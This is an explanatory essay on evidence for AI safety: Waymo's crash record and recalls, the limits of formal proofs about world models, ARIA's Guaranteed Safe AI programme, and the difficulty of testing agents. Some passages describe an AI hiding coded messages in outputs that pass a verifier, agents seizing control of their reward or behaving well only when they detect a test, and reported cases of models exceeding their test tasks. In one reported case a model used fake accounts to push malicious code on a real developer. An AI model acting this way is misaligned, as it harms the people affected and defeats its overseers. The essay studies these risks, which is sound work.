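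Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). They had 14 injury crashes, 81% fewer (68–89%), and no deaths. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet that was no safer would have a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. Over 271 million miles, it would be expected to have about six, but could still have only three by chance.

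The two analyses agree on the reduction in injury crashes but use very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. An adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the places where its taxis drive. Teoh and colleagues also used a narrower definition of a crash for Waymo's cars, which lowered Waymo's rate in San Francisco from 0.67 to 0.31.

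The comparison least favorable to Waymo would use its higher count of its own crashes and the lower human rate, and its cars would still have 47% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. That comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, but it shows that the choice of benchmark greatly changes the size of the advantage without reversing it.

Some of the difference may be because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' count were empty, which put fewer people at risk. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did.

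Insurance claims provide another check, because the people who file them don't work for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. It had 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so the advantage isn't mainly due to Waymo's cars being new.

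All this evidence is about Waymo, not driverless cars in general. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless cars run by another company, Cruise, had 41 crashes that people would probably have reported, but they could not calculate a rate because Cruise had not published enough mileage data. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

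### Faults that testing missed

Waymo evaluates each software release against safety criteria before using it on the road, but these checks did not prevent a fault that let its cars drive past school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the cause. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and then drive past it.

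The first known case was on 22 September, and police issued 12 citations over the next two months. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided on a recall, which is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. No car had hit anyone. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so testing each part separately could easily have missed the fault.

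NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another fault. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down but not stop, even if the water was too deep to cross.

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones both before and after an attempted fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

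Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department told KQED that the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).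 Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets but continued on ordinary streets.

Waymo then announced two recalls on 20 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for that fault when it filed the recall. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had been reported in connection with the closed-lane fault, and one report said that an update for the police-signal fault was already in use.

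Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if the entries were independent, the chance of a collision on each could be as high as 24%. They probably weren't independent, because cars running the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, as seven did on 18 May.

Waymo's comparison shows a good record on city streets, but it excludes freeways, so it gives no evidence about driving on them. It also gives no evidence about driving in snow, because the cities it covers have no appreciable snowfall.

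### Is a better average enough?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues that a lower crash rate than the human average does not by itself make a driverless car safe. Teoh and colleagues agree. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so a car can crash less often than average and still drive worse than a careful person.

Waymo's cars may still have a lower injury crash rate than sober, attentive drivers. If impaired or distracted people accounted for 10% of miles and 40% of injury crashes, the other drivers would have two-thirds of the average crash rate, and Waymo's reduction compared with them would be about 73% instead of 82%. The actual figure can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles people drive while drunk or distracted. In other tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver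 who is watching the hazard.

Average safety can also improve while one group becomes less safe. Teoh and colleagues couldn't rule this out for cyclists. They found three cyclist crashes, slightly more than the human rate would predict, with an interval from 62% fewer to 269% more. Waymo's later, larger record has 9 injury crashes involving cyclists where 65 would be expected, so its cars are unlikely to have shifted risk onto cyclists as a group.

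Recent changes in safety are hard to detect from the average. Waymo combines results from all its software versions, whereas Salako and Muhammad recommend recording the version and driving conditions with each decision. Waymo drove about 16 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If a bad update made its cars as dangerous as human drivers for a month, they would probably have three or four serious crashes that month, but the cumulative record would still show roughly 90% fewer serious crashes than for human drivers.

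Defenders of the comparison say that the alternative to a driverless car is usually a human driver. Jonathan Adkins, who leads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), says in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He also told Smart Cities Dive that data from millions of miles should count for more than a viral video. Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which releasing cars only slightly safer than humans prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

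This is a strong argument against banning the cars from streets where they have a good record, but a weak one for leaving a known fault uncorrected, because fixing the fault can make a car safer even if it is already safer than a human driver. Waymo seems to accept this, since its safety board decided on a recall even after looking at how often people illegally pass school buses. To establish whether its cars are safe enough, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it prepares before release. It says its comparison with human drivers is not meant for that purpose.

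### Effects outside the crash record

Crash rates per mile can fall while the number of crashes rises, if driverless taxis add enough traffic. Waymo argues that its cars would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase, which it considers unrealistic. The 80% figure is wrong. If x miles by human drivers give way to y miles by Waymo, and Waymo has 18% of the human injury-crash rate, injury crashes increase when

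0.18y > x

so Waymo would have to drive more than 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaced. A taxi that drives one mile empty for each mile with a passenger is far below this limit. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, x is zero and any extra mileage adds some risk.

Finding out which case is more common requires knowing what passengers would have done otherwise and how far the cars travel empty. Waymo publishes its mileage by location, but Teoh and colleagues found no figures that separate occupied from empty miles. Other companies publish little or no mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data collection system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. He was talking about crashes, which are much easier to count than changes in how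 people travel.

Delays to emergency services may not appear in crash data. If a driverless taxi blocks a fire engine for two minutes without touching it, Waymo's comparison does not count the incident, even if someone dies in the fire. Dispatch records could help researchers measure such delays, but to estimate the harm, researchers would also need data on similar calls without an obstruction. Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study includes such an analysis.

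Neither covers jobs. Government surveys count people who drive for a living, but a fall in their number could have many causes. Researchers could compare cities that have driverless taxis with similar cities that don't, but Waymo's published record covers only five cities, so they would have trouble separating the taxis' effect from that of other local changes.

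## Can a proof about a model of the world replace tests?

Waymo's record is evidence only about the kinds of road and weather in which its cars have driven. A proof can cover every situation that a model of the world allows, including ones nobody has tested. Some AI researchers therefore hope to provide a proof of safety for everything a powerful AI system does. But such a proof is only as reliable as its model, and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much assurance these proofs give.

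### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning system at Thule, Greenland, indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the warning because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

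Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, concluded that proving the software correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Programmers start from a model that includes only some features of the world, and they write both the specification and the program in the model's terms. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program satisfies the specification. Smith thought "relative consistency" would be a more honest name, since the proof compares two descriptions that people wrote.

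He gave the example of a program that splits a number C into factors. The specification is to find A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer proves that the program meets this specification, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If the programmer changes the specification to forbid 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Both proofs are sound, but the specifications still allow answers the programmer didn't want.

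The moon would have caused a false alarm even if the designers had specified exactly what they wanted in terms of radar signals and missiles, because their model didn't include the moon. In Jackson and Zave's scheme, the fault was in W, the assumptions about the world. Smith pointed out that logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. Simulation doesn't fill this gap, because it relies on the same kind of model.

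But engineers can check a particular model without a general theory. Smith noted that a robot arm can use cameras or force sensors to check whether a wheel is where the arm's model puts it. He thought that models work best in "systematic" domains, such as warehouse stock or the flight paths of aircraft coming in to land, where people have already defined the relevant objects and relationships. He expected them to work much worse for negotiations or teaching. He wrote that people usually come to trust programs through long use in their real setting, and that a proof is "at best added insurance", but he hoped that the missile-defence software the United States was planning would never get a real test.

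The philosopher James Fetzer started a fiercer dispute in 1988 with his article *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that people can prove theorems about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about a program running on a physical machine, because only observation can show how a machine will behave. Ten computer scientists replied in a letter the next year that he had misrepresented the purpose of verification. Both sides could have accepted that the program gives the right output if the chip carries out its instructions as its makers describe. The proof shows that the output follows from this condition, and tests of the chip provide evidence that the condition holds.

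### Models of open systems

Chips are unusually easy to model because engineers design them to behave predictably. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) considers a much harder case, the models of groundwater and rock that American officials were using to judge whether buried nuclear waste would stay in place. It concludes that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system.

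Their main reason was that natural systems are open, so a model of one always depends on facts that people know only in part. A groundwater model depends on how easily water flows through the rock at every point, but hydrologists can measure this at only a few. Agreement with observations doesn't show that a model is right either, because two different models can give the same output and two errors in one model can cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues allowed that successful predictions "confirm" a model, meaning that each one makes the model more probable.

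For example, suppose the concentration of a pollutant in a well rises by 1% in the first year. In one model it keeps rising by the same amount each year, and in another it rises each year by 1% of its current value. After ten years the total rise is 10% in the first model and 10.5% in the second, so measurements accurate to 1% can't distinguish them. After 1,000 years, the concentration is 11 times its starting value in the first model and about 21,000 times in the second.

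Engineers can reply that this demands more than they mean by "validation". They ask whether a model is accurate enough for a stated purpose, not whether it is true or the only one that fits. The model of Jackson's lift leaves out nearly everything about motors, but it is good enough if the car stops close to the floor. This is a good reply, and most people who test AI systems use "validation" this way. But some officials did mean more. Oreskes and colleagues quote the US Department of Energy's definition, by which a valid model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

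Part of their argument also applies to the weaker meaning. Modellers usually adjust a model until it fits the data, then check it against data they held back. Oreskes and colleagues report that this check typically fails and the modellers then adjust the model again. A fit obtained this way is weak evidence about conditions unlike those in the data. Such conditions rarely arise for lifts, but they may for a waste store, which has to last for thousands of years. An AI system may create new conditions itself by acting in ways nobody has before.

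### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed putting models of the world at the centre of AI safety. The 17 authors include Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. ChatGPT's testers examined it for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a flaw that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing what triggers it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

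Their approach has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing how far the system satisfies the safety specification in the world model. Other people can check its work.

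In Jackson and Zave's scheme, the world model is W. The safety specification is R, not S, despite its name, because it describes effects in the world and not just outputs. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

Suppose an AI system decides when to charge a battery that supports a power grid, and the battery must stay below 50 degrees. The world model describes how charging heats the battery. The AI system proposes a charging plan, and the verifier approves the plan only if it can prove that the temperature stays below 50 degrees in the model.

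Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none at all, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited and models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. They count only the upper grades as guaranteed safe. They also require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification, which is far harder for harm in general than for the battery's temperature.

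They accept that a world model may be wrong, and show in a footnote how a guarantee can allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε on each step, and the verifier proves that the system is safe in the model for n steps, then

P(safe in the real world for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the probability that the system stays safe for 1,000 steps is at least 99.9%. For a million steps, the bound is only 37%, and a controller that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in about 28 hours.

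The value of ε has to come from evidence. By the zero-failure formula, showing that the model is wrong on fewer than one step in a million requires comparing its predictions with the world on about three million steps and finding no error. Tests are still necessary, but they now measure the model instead of the AI system.

That can be a large improvement. The battery's owner can check the model against a thermometer at every step instead of waiting for a fire, and at ten steps a second, three million steps take about 83 hours. Steps on one afternoon share the same weather, so the owner would want readings from a whole year, but this is still far easier than counting rare accidents. The owner can also reuse the model with a new AI system, because the battery heats up just as it did before, whereas the old system's accident record may be of little use. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to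 spread the cost of safety over many systems.

Reusing the evidence is risky, however, because the new AI system might operate the battery in ways that the old one never did, such as charging it in very short bursts, and nobody has checked the model under those conditions. An AI system that searches hard for profitable plans may even favour plans that the model is wrong about. If the model wrongly omits the heat from short bursts, plans full of them will look both safe and profitable. ε can therefore be much higher for the plans that the AI system picks than for typical ones.

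### Bounds instead of exact predictions

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He also thinks that a proof would need detailed data about the starting state, and that any guarantee would last only a short time. His example is the *Perseverance* spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its onboard software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing and didn't even rule out a defective transistor stopping the computer.

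Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect. But she argues, much as Yudkowsky does with the 30-ton bridge, that a rough model can support a guarantee if its errors are on the safe side. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 is not exact, but it is accurate whether the real temperature is 20 or 49.

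Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation. For every state s and action a,

what can really happen next ⊆ what the model allows to happen next

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If nothing that the model allows is harmful, then nothing that can really happen is harmful. The model may also allow many things that never happen. This costs some usefulness but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

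For the battery, the engineers might assume only that charging heats it by no more than 2 degrees a minute. If the thermometer reads 40 and is accurate to 1 degree, the temperature after t minutes is at most

41 + 2t

This stays below 50 for any charge shorter than 4.5 minutes, so the verifier can approve a charge of four minutes. The engineers don't need to know the exact starting temperature or how heat moves inside the battery, which answers Dickson's objection about starting data. However, the verifier can also reject safe charges. If this battery really heats by half a degree a minute, a charge of 15 minutes would have been safe, but the verifier would reject it.

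The guarantee fails if the real world does something the model does not allow. A damaged cell might heat the battery by 5 degrees a minute, and the approved four-minute charge would then take it from 40 to 60 degrees. The proof would still be valid, as it was for Jackson's lift with a worn part. Soundness is therefore a claim about batteries that engineers have to support with measurements and a safety margin.

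Some models work well without being sound. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, so the robot's makers represented it with three extra springs. The robot could beat most human players, but nobody has proven a limit on the simulation's error, so a model of this kind can't support a guarantee by itself.

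Ammann's most ambitious example addresses Dickson's doubt that anyone could prove that a DNA synthesis machine is safe. Ammann says that predicting the full course of an infection is impossible but unnecessary. She argues that scientists could rule out infection by a virus by modelling each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any could help the virus enter. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she says it is too hard for current methods. Over-approximation makes the problem far smaller here, but the result is a guarantee only if the list of surface proteins is complete and the models of how the proteins interact are sound.

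Dickson also complains that advocates of the approach promise proofs when they could at best offer estimates. Ammann answers that there is a middle ground. A verifier might prove that two machines never run at the same time, or that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 degrees. It might also produce an estimate that provably approaches the right answer with more computation, though nobody can fully trust such an estimate at any given moment. This is a fair correction, because a proven limit of 1% isn't a claim of certainty. But like the 50 degrees, the 1% is a fact about the model, and it holds in the world only if the model is accurate.

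A very capable AI system could also hide something harmful, such as a coded message, in an output that passes the check. If 1,024 plans satisfy the safety specification, the AI system can convey up to 10 bits of information by choosing among them. Ammann proposes that the verifier also prove that the solution is unique. The AI system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical tasks have many good solutions, so she also suggests a weaker rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

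### Monitors and backup controllers

Designers can also prepare for the model being wrong. A runtime monitor compares readings from the working system with the model's predictions and triggers a fallback when they differ. The battery's monitor could stop the charge as soon as the temperature rose by more than 2 degrees in a minute. With the damaged cell, it would detect this rise within about half a minute, when the battery had warmed by 2 or 3 degrees and was still well below 50.

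Dalrymple and colleagues point out that stopping isn't always safe, for example when a self-driving car is moving. They want a simpler, trustworthy backup system to take over and bring the machine to a safe state. Ammann explains how such a backup also answers Dickson's objection that guarantees would last only a short time. In the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the machine while a simple backup controller stands by. At each step, the system checks only that the backup could still recover if it had to take over, without any proof that the advanced controller is safe.

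Suppose the delivery robot moves towards a wall at 1.5 metres per second, under the control of a neural network. The backup controller simply brakes. The brakes reduce the robot's speed by 1.5 metres per second every second, so the robot needs

v²/(2a) = 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres

to stop, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. Any position at least 0.75 metres from the wall is therefore recoverable. The system makes a check ten times a second, and the robot moves 0.15 metres between checks:

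| Distance from the wall | After one more step | After two more steps | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 m | 1.00 m | 0.85 m | The neural network continues |
| 1.00 m | 0.85 m | 0.70 m | The backup takes over at the next step |
| 0.85 m | – | – | The backup brakes, and the robot stops 0.10 m from the wall |

Each check covers only a fifth of a second, but the guarantee has no time limit because the robot is always somewhere the backup can stop it, however badly the neural network behaves. The world model only has to cover the brakes, the sensors and the next two steps. This is the best answer to Jilk's claim that validation needs a complete model of the world, at least for machines that can reach a safe state.

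The guarantee holds only if the brakes are as strong as the model assumes. On wet pavement they might slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second. It would then need 1.125 metres to stop, and it would hit the wall. A monitor would detect the weak braking too late, because the backup brakes only when the robot has no room to spare. The designers could assume weaker brakes from the start or have the robot test them every morning. But they would have to anticipate the problem, and knowing that pavements get wet may not be enough, since the designers of the aircraft that landed at Warsaw also knew about wet runways.

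Backups can fail for stranger reasons. When people first recognised the problem with the moon at Thule, they tried to override the warning system, but according to Smith, the attempt failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

A monitor also cannot detect a mismatch that its sensors don't register. At Thule, the reflections looked enough like missiles that the system classified them as such. A monitor using the same radar and the same categories would probably have found nothing wrong. The people who assessed the warning rejected it partly because of Khrushchev's location, which the model did not include.

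For some systems, it isn't clear what a backup controller would do. Once the letting agent has sent a tenant a false promise, no simple controller can return the world to a safe state. The agent could stop sending messages, but the tenant may already have given up a job to move.

### Which domains the approach fits

Ammann thinks the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally defining safety for it seems intractable. She also excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless so many people are involved that their collective behaviour is regular.

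Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This over-approximation works for a pedestrian, who can move only a few metres in a second. It is hard to apply to chatbots, because someone who reads a message might do almost anything afterwards. A model that allows every possible response includes harmful ones, so the verifier has to reject every message. If the model leaves out the unlikely responses, it is no longer sound, because a reader might still respond in one of those ways.

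*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has a more ambitious scope, with examples that include robots that help people at home, a system that diagnoses diseases and a system that stabilises the climate. The climate example needn't contradict Ammann, because averages over decades can be predictable when the weather isn't. But she presents the approach as safety engineering, not as a general solution to the risks of AI. It is for AI systems that are too dangerous for people to use directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles, which might let them act in ways that no existing world model allows for.

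Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who works on machine learning, objects that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because such a proof "relies on perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification", meaning that the designers would have to know exactly how much they don't know. Ammann replies that designers can list the states that a particular machine must avoid, rather than define safety in general, and use AI to search for gaps in the list by generating surprising examples. Ammann adds that they can also rely on a backup controller, so that the proof only has to show that the machine can recover.

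These replies narrow the task but don't refute Dietterich. A sound model has to allow for everything that can happen, and nobody can confirm that a model of an open world does. The replies work to the extent that engineers can limit what can happen, with a fence, a circuit breaker or a low top speed. Ammann's list of excluded domains suggests that she and Dietterich disagree less about open worlds than about how much useful work AI systems can do in closed ones.

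Dalrymple and colleagues have two further arguments against this kind of objection. The first is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. This is true, but different methods need different assumptions. A randomised trial of the battery's controller would require no theory of how batteries heat up, although it would provide little evidence about rare fires. The second argument is that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could plan reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow, because a dangerous plan needs a model of only one route to its goal, while a guarantee has to cover every route. The AI system's own model might also be impossible for people to read.

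Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that Dalrymple and colleagues' approach only moves the problem from whether the AI system is safe to whether the world model and the safety specification are right. Ammann makes a similar point in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a research programme. She writes that as proofs become more common, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

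Moving a problem is useful if it makes the problem easier, so the objection is weak for the robot and the wall. People only have to judge how well the brakes and sensors work, instead of judging a neural network with millions of parameters. The objection is strong for the letting agent, because the world model would have to describe tenants, landlords, the law and the housing market, and would be much harder to check than the agent.

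Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These could show that nobody has swapped the software, but someone would still have to inspect the robot's brake pads to check that they are as thick as the model assumes.

### The British programme

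Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple set it up and led it at first. According to Ammann, the original plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The programme's backers hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

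ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), an interview with Dalrymple, announced that ARIA had cancelled a competition just before choosing a team to develop specialised AI for writing the models and proofs. General AI systems were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected and would probably soon be able to do much of this work. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the team to the programme's tools, which include languages for writing world models and software for checking proofs.

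ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the first focus. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that those projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat. Rapid progress had since undermined the hope that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems behind it, so ARIA put more weight on strengthening what other AI systems might attack. In the plan from May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple also said that ARIA needed results sooner and that feedback is much faster in information technology.

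The change does not refute the approach, because none of these reasons is that a world model turned out to be false or that a method of proof failed. ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is "unchanged", and the 2026 plan still covers controlling physical systems as the tools mature. The existing physical projects are continuing, including one on the supply of medicines, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how it works. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are still working on ways to "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system.

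But the cancelled round would have provided evidence about physical outcomes, and that evidence will now come later, if at all. ARIA is instead spending £22 million on eight projects to produce proofs for real software and hardware. Success would show that AI can make proofs practical for large programs, but it would be much weaker evidence that anyone can write a sound model of a hospital or a street.

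Proofs are better suited to cybersecurity because engineers can state most of W precisely. Ammann cites a project run by the American defence research agency DARPA that used proofs to protect the software of vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The verified parts withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Even so, ARIA isn't relying on proofs alone. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), warns that a specification may be incomplete, that designers may overlook a way to attack, and that assumptions may fail in use. ARIA therefore planned eight-week cycles in which teams spend six weeks building and verifying a system, and an independent team then spends a week trying to break it. The proofs also don't cover attacks that trick people or exploit a badly configured system. ARIA estimates that attacks on the code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

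### What AI makes cheaper

Proofs about software used to take a huge amount of work. ARIA reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, general-purpose language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs since then.

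As in Omohundro's proposal, people need to trust only the program that checks a proof, not the AI system that writes it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this checker can be a few hundred lines of code written by people. AI therefore makes it much easier to prove that a system meets its specification, or that a requirement follows from a world model.

A proof helps most when the software is the main source of risk. In the earlier calculation for the delivery robot, nearly all of the bound came from the assumptions about the world, not from the software. But a neural network that steers a robot may often break its specification, and adding a verified backup controller could then remove most of the risk.

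AI can also help with the world model by drafting it from the scientific literature, comparing it with data and suggesting what the designers have left out. For example, an AI system asked today what else might reflect a radar signal would surely mention the moon. Ammann hopes for assistants of this kind, but doesn't want to automate the modelling completely, because a mistaken or misaligned AI system could then put errors into the assumptions the proof relies on. She wants people to be able to read and audit the finished model.

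A computer can check whether every step of a proof is valid without any physical measurements, but it can't check that way whether the model is accurate. An AI system might prove overnight that a charging schedule is safe for the battery's whole life, provided that the battery never heats by more than 2 degrees a minute. Someone would still have to age some batteries and measure them to find out whether a ten-year-old battery heats faster than that.

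## What can a test show when failure is irreversible or the system knows it is being tested?

A capable AI agent may behave differently when it knows it is being tested, and a failure during the test may be irreversible. Battery tests avoid both problems because a battery heats up the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, and engineers can replace one that catches fire on the test bench. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that nobody could safely test some future agents at all.

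Their argument applies to long-term planning agents, which choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. One example would be a system that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over several years. The argument doesn't cover a program that reads mammograms or forecasts tomorrow's weather, however accurate it becomes.

### Dangerous or uninformative

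Suppose people reward an agent for good work and can withhold the reward for bad work. The agent could get more reward by taking control of it and stopping people from interfering. If the agent is able to do this, it has a reason to do so whenever it gets the chance, and its developers want to know whether it would.

If a test gives an agent a real chance to escape human control and the agent takes it, the test has caused the disaster. If the chance is fake and the agent can tell, a dangerous agent will behave as well as a safe one. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre CHAI, asks how testers could find out, without giving a system the opportunity to bypass human control, whether it would do so.

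A landlord who wants to know whether his letting agent would steal faces a small version of this problem. Giving the agent access to an account holding £10,000 would be a good test, but he could lose the money. A fake account at a bank that doesn't exist would cost him nothing, but the agent might notice that it's fake. He could put £50 in a real account, but the agent might leave £50 alone and still take £10,000.

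The dilemma assumes that no test can be both contained and convincing to the agent. This is more plausible for a very capable agent than for a weak one, which may mistake a fake opportunity for a real one, or act on a real one and fail. So even if the argument is right about future agents, tests of current ones could still be useful.

Cohen and colleagues propose that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. Requiring a safety test only after an agent is built would be too late, because the agent would already exist and passing the test would mean little. But regulators would have to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable" before anyone had built them. They could measure resources such as computing power, but these are only a proxy for capability, and a better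 training method might produce an equally capable agent with fewer resources.

### Tests that reached real people

Several tests in 2026 proved dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

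The model could reach these people because AISI had given it internet access, so that it would have the same tools as a real attacker. Afterwards, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes make the tests safer, but restricting the model's access also makes them less realistic.

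Other tests became dangerous by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July.

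These incidents support Cohen and colleagues' worry that realistic tests can do harm. But they also suggest that the dilemma does not fully apply to current models, because the tests were informative and people could recover from the harm.

### When nobody can recover from the first error

Trial and error works only if people survive the first error and can act on what they learn, as Waymo did after its cars drove past school buses.

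Statistical testing also relies on recoverable failures. Showing that a failure occurs on fewer than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without one. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure during those runs is 95%. The test is working as intended if that failure is a crushed parcel, but if the failure is irreversible, testing at that rate will probably cause the harm the test was meant to rule out.

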